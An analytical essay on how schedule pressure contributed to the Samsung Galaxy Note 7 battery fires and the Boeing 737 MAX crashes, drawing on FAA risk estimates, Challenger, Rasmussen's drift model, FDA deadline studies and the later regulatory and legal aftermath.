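When Exponent first examined Manufacturer B's cells, it found nothing wrong with their pouch, design or manufacture. The bad welds appeared in cells that Amperex made after that investigation ended. The most natural explanation is that something changed in production, but the first sample may also have been too small to include a bad cell. If 5 percent of cells had bad welds, for example, a random sample of 20 would have a 36 percent chance of containing no bad cells.

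Amperex may have had to raise its output quickly to replace Samsung SDI's batteries, and its workmanship may have suffered. The timing fits, since Samsung had about 1 million phones to replace in the United States alone. A missing piece of tape also suggests that somebody skipped a step in assembly. But White gives no reason for the change, and a worn welding tool could leave bad burrs at any rate of output, so the link between the exchange programme and the bad welds is still only an inference. Amperex's production records would help settle the matter if they showed how many cells it made each week, on which machines, and when the bad welds began.

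Samsung could have offered only refunds until it understood the problem, which would have avoided depending on a new batch of batteries. It took more than three months after withdrawing the phone to explain the fires. But Apple was launching the iPhone 7 that September, and a customer with a refund could easily have bought one, so an exchange was a way to keep the customer with Samsung. Samsung may have had that in mind, although it may equally have believed that a phone with a different supplier's battery was safe.

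### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots

By 5 November 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had enough evidence about a possible cause to do a preliminary risk assessment, and it concluded it had to act urgently. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin the next day, and the FAA issued its emergency directive on 7 November. The FAA describes the directive as an interim measure and says it then told Boeing to address the flight control software.

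In the bulletin, Boeing warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft trim its nose down repeatedly, for up to 10 seconds at a time, until the pilots used both switches that cut power to the stabilizer trim. Boeing also listed nine warnings and other effects that a bad sensor might cause.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA mentioned MCAS by name. FAA staff had removed the name from a draft of the directive. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, explained to Congress that a name missing from the pilots' manuals might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, the former Air Force chief scientist, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the directive was "clearly insufficient". In her view, the list of symptoms was too long to help pilots identify the fault, and what they experienced would differ significantly from an ordinary runaway stabilizer.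 She thought the FAA's failure to require any training was more important.

The omission of MCAS's name probably made little difference to the second crash. On 10 November, after many airlines had asked for information, Boeing sent them a technical description of MCAS, and newspapers were writing about it within two days. The lack of training is more likely to have mattered, because the Ethiopian crew had to carry out the procedure at high speed with several alarms sounding.

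On 27 November Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots. A Boeing official rejected the description of MCAS as vulnerable to a single failure, arguing that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't known MCAS was on the aircraft. Boeing was already planning changes, including one to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly, and an official expected them to be final in "maybe six weeks-ish".

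### The projection of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018 FAA staff prepared a numerical estimate of the danger. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's standard method for assessing an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. For a fault that occurs at random, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the calculation as:

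Fleet risk = flight hours remaining × failure rate × conditional probability × severity

The first two terms give the expected number of faults over the fleet's remaining life. The conditional probability is the chance that a fault leads to an unsafe outcome, and severity is how bad that outcome is. The result is a number of fatal accidents or deaths, depending on how the analyst expresses severity.

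FAA staff assumed that the MAX fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. (The FAA's *TARAM Handbook* calls this kind of multiplier the fatal injury ratio.) From these assumptions, they estimated that there would be 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

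Some of the other inputs can be calculated by working backwards. If 1 fault in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 faults over the life of the fleet. Dividing the deaths by the crashes gives about 190 deaths per crash, or 181 people on board and nine on the ground.

Published accounts differ on how long the fleet would fly. The House Committee gives 30 years, or about one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45 years, or about one every three. They also disagree about whether the estimate allowed for the emergency directive. The Committee understood that the FAA expected 15 crashes even with the directive in force, while Marco News reports that the FAA expected that many if nothing improved after the Lion Air crash.

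The FAA must at least issue a directive when the expected number of crashes exceeds 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The expected number for the MAX was 770 times that threshold. The FAA had issued its MAX directive almost a month before this result, although The Columbian presents the directive as a response to it. Peter DeFazio, the Committee's chairman, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 fatal accidents or fewer.

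### Why the FAA thought it could wait

FAA staff judged the risk low enough for the MAX to keep flying until airlines had installed the new software, according to a form published with the record of a December 2019 hearing (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). This judgment can be reconciled with a projection of 15 crashes because the projection covered thousands of aircraft over several decades, while the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, when the fleet would still be small. In a similar calculation on 15 November, Boeing's safety review board assumed a fleet of 560 aircraft before the fix.

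A rough calculation from these figures shows how much the short interval mattered:

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.000107 crashes per aircraft per year

560 × (8 ÷ 12) × 0.000107 ≈ 0.04 crashes in eight months

That is about a 4 percent chance of another crash before the fix, or under 3 percent assuming the fleet flies for 45 years. That is a lot to accept on behalf of passengers who didn't know about the risk, since at 190 deaths per crash the expected toll is seven or eight people. But someone who believed the figure could reasonably have thought another crash unlikely.

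The figure depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. The table repeats the calculation with the other inputs unchanged.

| Pilots assumed to respond wrongly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in the eight months before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 2 |

Some evidence supported the last row. Two crews had faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, and one of them crashed. Of the two Boeing pilots in the 2012 simulator tests, one took more than ten seconds to react. These samples are tiny, and the Lion Air crews had not seen the emergency directive, but these results were a reason to try a much worse assumption before relying on 1 in 100.

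It is unclear how FAA staff chose that number for the MAX. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had once chosen the same number for a different analysis by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative".

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the National Academies panel that conducted the review. The panel recommended that the FAA account for uncertainty in TARAM's inputs, and found that the agency had only one recognized expert in the method.

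An FAA representative said that these analyses often exaggerate the danger of a crash, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*. The next crash came 97 days after this analysis. The Ethiopian crash alone would not prove the 4 percent estimate wrong, since unlikely events do sometimes happen, but two such crashes in the aircraft's first two years of service make the estimate look far too low.

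### The delayed software fix

Six weeks after the meeting with the pilots' union would have been early January 2019. The FAA's July estimate may not contradict the Boeing official's, because the official was talking about finishing the changes and the FAA also had to allow time for airlines to install them. Even so, the work was clearly behind the six-week estimate by March.

The training for the revised MCAS was also unfinished. On 13 December the FAA asked Boeing to propose some. On 30 January Boeing proposed Level A training, which requires pilots only to review written material. It argued that the MCAS differences between the old and new 737s "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", and that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manuals. On 1 March the FAA official in charge agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that such light training would be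 enough. The evaluation was scheduled for 13 March in simulators in Miami, but flight 302 crashed before then, and the FAA grounded the MAX on the 13th.

The final repair was much broader than Boeing's first plan. According to the FAA, Boeing first concentrated on the conditions that made MCAS activate and reset. In the final version, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the elevator. The review also found an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers that the crew would have had to respond to quickly, so Boeing made the computers check each other. By August 2020 the FAA had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The six-week estimate was probably for a narrower repair, though it was optimistic even for that.

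### Protecting sales or trusting a mistaken diagnosis

Boeing had a lot to lose from a grounding in November 2018. It delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. At Moody's estimate of profit per aircraft, those deliveries were worth roughly $2 billion. Boeing also still had its training promise to keep, and the January letter seems to continue the arguments it had made to the FAA since 2013.

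The deliveries show that Boeing benefited from the decision to keep the MAX flying, but they don't show why the FAA, which doesn't sell aircraft, made that decision. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports Dickson's explanation that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough.

Other evidence suggests that the FAA's leaders did believe this. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told congressional staff that what it learned about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, including the system's reliance on a single sensor, did not seriously concern him. He said the cockpit's design depended on pilots intervening. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told two congressmen that the crash was a "one-off". That month the FAA's Boeing office drafted a review that found no breach of the rules in MCAS's certification.

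The FAA kept to this view for three days after the second crash. By 12 March, aviation authorities in China, Britain and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA's acting head said that the agency had found "no systemic performance issues". FAA staff finished another risk analysis the same day, based on the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian crash, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. On 13 March, satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA then grounded the aircraft. It had insisted on having data before it did this, even though it had let the MAX fly for four months on a guess about how pilots would react.

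The FAA misjudged pilots more than it misjudged the aircraft. Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in later written answers, he said the agency had already decided that MCAS needed a design change by the time it issued the directive. The FAA therefore knew roughly what was wrong within nine days of the crash, but misjudged how dangerous the fault would be until Boeing fixed it.

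Boeing contributed to that misjudgment. The FAA did not fully understand the company's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Boeing had also apparently never given the agency the ten-second simulator result. But on 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of combined failures after making MCAS more powerful. That should have prompted the FAA to reconsider whether the MAX was safe to fly in the meantime.

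The Committee's Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Before returning to the FAA in 2017, Bahrami had worked for an aerospace trade association whose leaders included Boeing officials. Capture could lead officials to share Boeing's view of pilots without thinking about its sales. The Committee's Republican leaders interpreted the inspector general's earlier timeline more favorably to the FAA, saying that the agency had followed its certification process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-examine, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020).

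A mistaken diagnosis is the better explanation of the FAA's conduct, but it is less convincing for Boeing, which had the ten-second result and was still arguing for minimal training. Boeing's safety review board also decided on 15 November that a bad sensor reading was a safety issue. It estimated that the chance of losing an aircraft because the crew responded inappropriately was more than 1 in a billion per flight, which is roughly the limit for a catastrophic fault. Boeing took the fault seriously enough to redesign MCAS, but in January it was still telling the FAA that pilots needed only reading material.

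### A different kind of deadline

No rival's launch date set either company's timetable. Airbus's A320neo had been in service for almost three years when Lion Air flight 610 crashed. Apple's new phone may have made refunds less attractive to Samsung, but Samsung had to act in September 2016 because its phones were catching fire.

Delaying a launch postpones income and may lose customers to a rival. Once the product is in use, stopping means paying for refunds or idle aircraft, and admitting that something is wrong. Working slowly on a fix while the product stays in use is also dangerous, because people are exposed to the fault every day. Withdrawing the product removes that danger and gives engineers more time. Samsung's exchange programme and the FAA's directive kept the products in use, so Samsung needed millions of good batteries within weeks and Boeing had to finish its software before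 another sensor failed.

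## Whether more time would have prevented the failures

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the right things. Scanning a few cells would have revealed the first Note 7 defect in well under a day. One of Boeing's own simulator tests contradicted its belief that pilots would react within four seconds, but Boeing held that belief for years afterward. Extra time would more likely have helped with the enlarged MCAS, which Boeing approved less than a year before certification, and with the replacement Note 7 batteries, which Samsung needed within weeks.

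### How a deadline can use up a safety margin

Neither case is a good example of a company dropping or shortening tests to meet a date, the obvious danger of launch pressure. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of avionics testing to save money, and nobody has connected those hours with MCAS. No published evidence shows that Samsung skipped a test to make its August launch, and the phone carrier that tested the Note 7 had its usual amount of time.

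A deadline can also leave too little time to redo work after a late change, and MCAS is the strongest example. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, asked in a letter to the FAA whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the side effects as MCAS grew "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". A proper reassessment would have meant revisiting the hazard ratings and the analysis of combined failures, and probably running more simulator tests, within about 11 months. Boeing did not attempt one because its engineers thought high speed was still the critical case. The approaching deadline may have discouraged people from questioning that judgment, but there is no documentary evidence that it did.

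Samsung's switch to Amperex's batteries was a late change too. With a few more weeks, Samsung could have cut open cells from each new batch and perhaps found the bad welds, though it could have done some of this in the time it had.

A deadline can force a company to make hard-to-reverse decisions early. The threat from Airbus pushed Boeing into re-engining the 737 in 2011, and the promise of Level B training followed within months. By July 2014 the promise was affecting the wording of pilots' checklists. A Boeing technical pilot wanted to present one trim technique as an intuitive basic skill, but a colleague feared that younger pilots who relied on automation no longer found it intuitive. The technical pilot replied, "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. He still had more than two and a half years before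 certification, but the promise had limited his options.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted regulators to decide when an old design can no longer support modern safety features, so that the manufacturer would have to change it or apply for a new certificate. This rule would have affected Boeing at the start of the programme, when changing the design was cheapest. Commitment to a design explains the Note 7 failure less well. Samsung committed to a thin phone with a large battery, but it sold other phones with similar proportions that did not catch fire.

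Deadlines may also shift the burden of proof. Normally the people who want to go ahead must show that a product is safe, but as the date approaches, the people who want to wait may have to show that it is dangerous. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this reversal at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Something similar happened at Boeing over training. In March 2017 its chief technical pilot wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator sessions for pilots moving to the MAX. An airline or regulator that wanted more caution had to win an argument with Boeing first. But the FAA had certified the aircraft almost three weeks before he wrote this, and Boeing stood to lose mostly money. There is no record of anyone asking Samsung to delay the Note 7, so we can't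 tell how it would have responded.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol, which made the boosters, had at first advised against launching below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, but Thiokol's managers reversed the advice over their engineers' objections. NASA had placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of earlier O-ring damage, but a project manager had waived it six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

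The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct". The launch decision looks like deliberate corner-cutting under schedule pressure, and she began her research expecting to find misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls choosing the three most controversial apparent rule violations for close study and finding that NASA's managers had fully complied with the agency's rules in each case.

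The mistake took years to develop, as Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. When a booster came back damaged, engineers at first treated the damage as an increased risk. After analysing it, they found a cause that seemed specific to that flight, fixed it and declared the remaining risk acceptable. The next time, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted, so it looked less alarming. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure comes to seem normal.

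Schedule pressure still contributed to the failure in this account. The engineers were increasingly worried about the boosters, but concern about cost and dates kept them from halting flights long enough to run more tests. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that weakened the argument for delaying the launch.

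The engineers had the data to make their case, although some of them later said, "we didn't have the data to convince NASA". After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against O-ring damage for all the previous launches and found a clear relationship. One more day might have been enough to draw that chart, but only if someone had thought of it.

Vaughan contrasts normalization with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows that something is wrong but does it anyway after weighing the likely penalty against the benefit. Such managers do exist, as in the Ford Pinto case, where company documents compared the cost of redesigning the car with a value for the lives that a redesign would save. But Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which Vaughan cites, found evidence of careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

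If a manager knowingly skips a check to meet a date, moving the date removes the reason for skipping it. But engineers who sincerely consider a flaw acceptable may spend the extra months on other work.

Boeing employees deliberately chose how they described MCAS, but the false assurance that it would shut down after a sensor fault was apparently an honest mistake. Neither is a very good example of normalization, in which people learn to live with repeated near misses or minor damage. Before the Lion Air crash, only one airline crew is known to have survived a false MCAS activation, on the same aircraft's previous flight.

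Barkett and colleagues, whose main subject is AI companies, treat the MAX as a case of normalization. They say that each change to MCAS was assessed and found acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which saw no documented safety analysis of the low-speed versions. Their argument about the FAA is stronger. They argue that after decades of generally successful work with Boeing, the agency had come to rely on trust instead of independent checks. Each safe aircraft produced under that arrangement would have made it look more reliable.

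The Note 7 was on sale for less than two months, so there was little time for anyone to get used to its faults. If Samsung had grown used to any fault, it may have been thin battery separators, since UL found that the Note 7's were thinner than those in earlier devices.

### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

Normalization explains how people come to accept a smaller margin. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) focuses more on why the margin keeps shrinking. Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described work as movement within a space with three boundaries: the points beyond which the organization fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, and operation becomes unsafe.

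People vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But they tend in one direction, because managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures lead away from the first two boundaries and toward the limit of safety. Unless something counters these pressures, the organization will probably drift that way until somebody crosses the limit, even if no one decides to take a serious risk.

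Backup protections can make the drift harder to notice, because when a system has several, the failure of one may have no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on whether other people, perhaps in another company, have already weakened the remaining protections. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people were responsible for its cargo, passenger numbers, harbours, timetable and crew. Each tried to run their own part efficiently, and none could easily see how their decisions together endangered the ship.

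Both products had protections that failed unnoticed. Most MAX aircraft flew normally without a working alert for disagreeing sensors, and a Note 7 battery could work without its insulating tape as long as the separator held.

Rasmussen doubted that a larger margin would solve the problem by itself, because people tend to adapt and use it up. A project team that gets two extra months may use them to add features. Safety campaigns can counter this tendency, but only while the organization keeps them going. He preferred to find the limit of safe operation and show it to the people working near it. He thought working close to a known limit might be safer than requiring a wide margin that pressure would wear away.

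The relevant time limit for MCAS was how long a pilot could take to respond before losing control of the aircraft. Telling the FAA and the airlines about the ten-second simulator result would have taken almost no time.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a later computer model that reproduced the drift in a variety of scenarios. This shows that Rasmussen's assumptions lead to the behaviour he predicted. But because the model is built on those assumptions, we can't use it to estimate how often real companies drift this way.

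### A model of testing time

A simple model can separate the effect of a rival from the effect of looking for the wrong fault. Suppose a company has a finished product and must choose how many days, T, to test it before launch. It wants to minimize its expected cost:

Cost = cT + pL·e^(−kT)

Here c is the cost of each day's delay, p is the chance that the product has a serious defect, L is what the company loses if it ships one, and k is the rate at which testing finds defects. The term e^(−kT) is the chance that a defect is still hidden after T days, so longer testing costs more but reduces the expected loss.

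The company should stop when another day of testing costs as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

c = kpL·e^(−kT), so T = ln(kpL/c) / k

If p is 20 percent, L is $5 billion, c is $5 million and k is 0.05 per day, the best testing time is about 46 days, which leaves a 2 percent chance of shipping a serious defect. The $5 billion loss is close to what Samsung said the Note 7 recall would cost, but the other numbers are invented.

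Now suppose that a rival is about to launch and each day of delay costs twice as much. The company should test for only 32 days, and the remaining risk doubles to 4 percent, even though its managers are rational and have made no mistake about the product. When the best T is above zero, the remaining risk is c/(kL), so doubling the cost of delay doubles the risk.

| Situation | Testing time the company chooses | Actual chance of shipping a serious defect |
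|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 46 days | 2% |
| A rival doubles the cost of delay | 32 days | 4% |
| The same rival, but tests find defects twice as fast | 23 days | 2% |
| No rival, but the company thinks p is 2% when it is 20% | 0 days | 20% |
| No rival, but the tests almost never find this defect (k = 0.001) | 0 days | 20% |

The last two rows look more like the Boeing and Samsung cases. A company that badly underestimates the chance of a defect sees no reason to test for it, whatever its rivals are doing. If the planned tests are not designed to find the defect, k is close to zero and more time barely reduces the risk. With k at 0.001, 46 days of testing would lower the risk from 20 percent to about 19 percent. A whole year would lower it to about 14 percent and cost $1.8 billion. If k is exactly zero, the risk stays at 20 percent however long the company tests.

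Boeing tested pilots' reactions to the MCAS fault without the stick shaker and false speed readings that would accompany it in flight. Repeating that test for another year would have produced much the same misleading results. Similarly, ordinary use of more Note 7s would have been a slow way to find a bent electrode inside the battery.

The model also shows when a short delay could matter. If Samsung's tests had been finding defects at 5 percent a day, launching ten days before the best date would have raised the remaining risk from 2 percent to 3.3 percent. Even then, most products launched ten days early would have been fine.

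The main weakness of the model is that it keeps k the same however long the tests last. Real engineers with time to spare may think of a new test, or ask a colleague to check an answer that sounded wrong. A relaxed schedule could therefore raise k as well as T, which is the best argument that more time would have prevented the MAX's failure. In June 2016, for example, somebody might have checked whether MCAS would shut down after a sensor fault. But Boeing could have spent a day on that check without postponing the launch by a year.

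### Hurried products that did not fail

Even if haste contributed to both failures, we can't tell from two disasters how dangerous haste is. Two failures among 20 rushed products would be a failure rate of 10 percent, but among 2,000 it would be 0.1 percent. To estimate how much risk haste adds, we would need to know how many products were rushed and how often products fail when nobody hurries.

People also look much harder for signs of haste after something goes wrong. When a phone catches fire, reporters ask its suppliers about long hours and changing specifications. They rarely ask the same questions about a successful phone, whose engineers may have slept at the office just as often.

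Samsung had also brought forward the launches of the 2015 Note and the 2016 Galaxy S, and it did not have to recall either phone for battery fires. This suggests that an earlier launch is not enough by itself to cause such a failure.

The A320neo is the closest comparison for the MAX. Airbus developed it slightly faster, and it had no fatal crash in the three years before regulators grounded the MAX. This is only one comparison, and Airbus had the easier job, but it is a reason to doubt that a re-engining programme of about five years is dangerous in itself.

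Boeing's 787 also fits poorly with the idea that haste causes such failures, because its long delay did not prevent the battery problems that led regulators to ground it. However, a late project can be under more schedule pressure than one that is on time, so the 787 is not a clear example of a company taking its time.

Studies of organizational accidents often have the same limitation. Rasmussen drew on court reports from Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all of them disasters. Barkett and colleagues also chose well-documented failures, and acknowledge that their cases show how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure".

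### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A better test would compare how often failures followed hurried and unhurried decisions, using many of each. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, and his colleagues tried this with prescription drugs in a study published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008.

Under agreements with the pharmaceutical industry that began in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from companies and promises quick reviews, aiming to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter's team compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They then checked which drugs later had serious safety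 problems, defined as receiving a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label, or leaving the market.

In the original results, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted that his team had missed "four or five of the black box warnings". He replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records, and he released his data with a 151-page memo. After the corrections, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others approved from 1993 to 2005 had such problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

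That is still a threefold difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can change the result a lot.

A more basic objection is that the drugs in the two groups may have differed. A drug with complicated evidence might take longer to review, so that the FDA decides on it close to the deadline, and might also be more likely to cause trouble later. The deadline would then seem dangerous even if it had no effect on the quality of the review.

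The dispute continued after Carpenter and three colleagues published a follow-up study in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study had left out obvious variables of this kind and that its data contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added variables they considered plausible, the relationship between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the criticism is serious and leaves the size of any deadline effect uncertain.

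The study is also about regulators, not the companies that develop the products, so it is more relevant to the FAA's decision to hand over its last reviews of MCAS in the months before certification than to the work of Boeing's or Samsung's engineers. Even on Carpenter's corrected figures, about 85 percent of the drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline neither received a black box warning nor left the market.

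## Whether the losses made the companies slow down

Boeing and Samsung each lost billions of dollars, and both corrected the faults that had ruined their products. Samsung also delayed its next big phone. But it is hard to argue that the losses made Boeing careful, even though a failed launch that costs far more than a delay ought to teach managers to wait without anyone forcing them. In January 2024, almost five years after the second MAX crash, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

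### What the failures cost

In January 2020, ten months into the grounding, Boeing estimated its cost at $18.6 billion, made up of compensation to airlines and higher production costs. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, a month earlier. He received no severance pay but kept shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but the pandemic had also reduced air travel, so the crashes explain only some of the cancellations.

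These losses were much larger than anything Boeing had saved on pilot training. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing puts that saving at $243.6 million, based on the company's own estimate of what full simulator training would have cost it. Comparing the two figures gives the risk at which the saving stopped being worthwhile:

$243.6 million ÷ $18.6 billion ≈ 0.013

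Avoiding simulator training made financial sense unless it raised the chance of a grounding by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A manager who trusted Boeing's hazard ratings would have put the added risk far lower than that, so even a huge potential loss would have been a weak deterrent.

Samsung's loss was smaller and passed more quickly. Its shares fell about 8 percent on 11 October 2016, as the company gave up on the Note 7, and closed at roughly 1.55 million won. On 23 January 2017, when Samsung explained the fires, they closed at 1.90 million won, according to *Samsung blames Galaxy Note 7 fires on faulty batteries*. Samsung also makes memory chips, which were selling very well, so the recovery doesn't show that investors had forgiven the phone division. But phone buyers did not stay away for long. The research firm IDC estimated that Samsung shipped about 311 million smartphones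 in 2016 and 317 million in 2017.

### Changes to the products and the rules

Fortune (2024) reported that regulators let the MAX fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had reduced the power of MCAS. Boeing also changed MCAS to use two sensors and gave up its promise that pilots could train without a simulator. It recommended simulator sessions in January 2020, and the FAA required them before pilots could fly the MAX again.

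According to the 2021 agreement, Boeing also created a permanent safety committee on its board and had all its engineers report through the chief engineer instead of the business units. The change in reporting could matter in a hurried programme, because an engineer who objects to a design no longer answers to the people responsible for delivering it.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It added requirements for safety assessments and studies of how crews respond to faults. It also barred the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, by then. Congress exempted them and required safety changes across the whole MAX fleet in return.

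The changes include a system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that newly built 737s must have these changes from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Boeing had recorded the problem with the stick shaker, a stall warning, in 2014, so some aircraft may not get the fix until 15 years later.

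Samsung's main reform was an eight-point battery check, which it announced in January 2017. It consists of:

- a durability test, which includes overcharging and extreme temperatures
- a visual inspection
- an X-ray
- a charge and discharge test
- a test for leaking chemical vapour
- taking batteries apart
- a test that simulates heavy use over a short period
- a check for changes in voltage

Either the X-ray or the disassembly could have revealed the bent electrode in the first Note 7 batteries.

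Samsung slowed down for at least one phone, its next flagship, the Galaxy S8. The company had been expected to unveil it at a trade show in February 2017, but Koh Dong-jin said it would come later so that Samsung could make sure it was safe. Samsung unveiled the phone on 29 March and began selling it on 21 April, about six weeks later in the year than the S7.

### The door-plug accident and the limit on output

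On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug so a repair crew could reach damaged rivets, then closed it without the bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody inspected the work.

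In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also criticized the FAA for not acting effectively on repeated problems with Boeing's records. Neither finding proves that Boeing was rushing, but skipped paperwork is the kind of shortcut that Edward Pierson blamed on schedule pressure at the same factory in 2018.

None of Boeing's repairs to MCAS could have prevented this accident. A company can fix the part that failed, and even change how it designs aircraft, without changing much about how it builds them.

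Another episode suggests that the people developing the aircraft had not fully learned the earlier lesson either. Boeing had discovered that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions unless the pilots turned it off. In 2023 it asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from the relevant safety rule for a few years while it designed a permanent fix. Boeing had relied too heavily on pilots with MCAS, and it was now proposing to rely on them to remember to turn off the anti-ice system so that it could deliver a late aircraft. It withdrew the request at the end of January 2024, under pressure from members of Congress after the door-plug accident.

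The FAA responded to the accident by capping Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Unlike a fine or a fall in the share price, the cap affects managers even if they don't believe another accident is likely, because it removes most of the reward for working faster. However, it limits only the number of aircraft, so Boeing could still build them badly.

### The criminal case

The US criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction or a trial of the company. The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's case updates page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, and from the appeals court.

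| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2021 | Prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to defer the case for three years |
| 14 May 2024 | The Justice Department notified the court that Boeing had breached the agreement |
| 24 July 2024 | Boeing and the department submitted a proposed guilty plea |
| 5 December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it |
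| 29 May 2025 | The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement |
| 6 November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the charge |
| 31 March 2026 | An appeals court denied the families' petitions |

Prosecutors charged Boeing with deception rather than with launching an unsafe aircraft, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. They did not ask for an independent monitor in 2021, partly because they thought the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. They also noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the expanded MCAS. In March 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors had charged.

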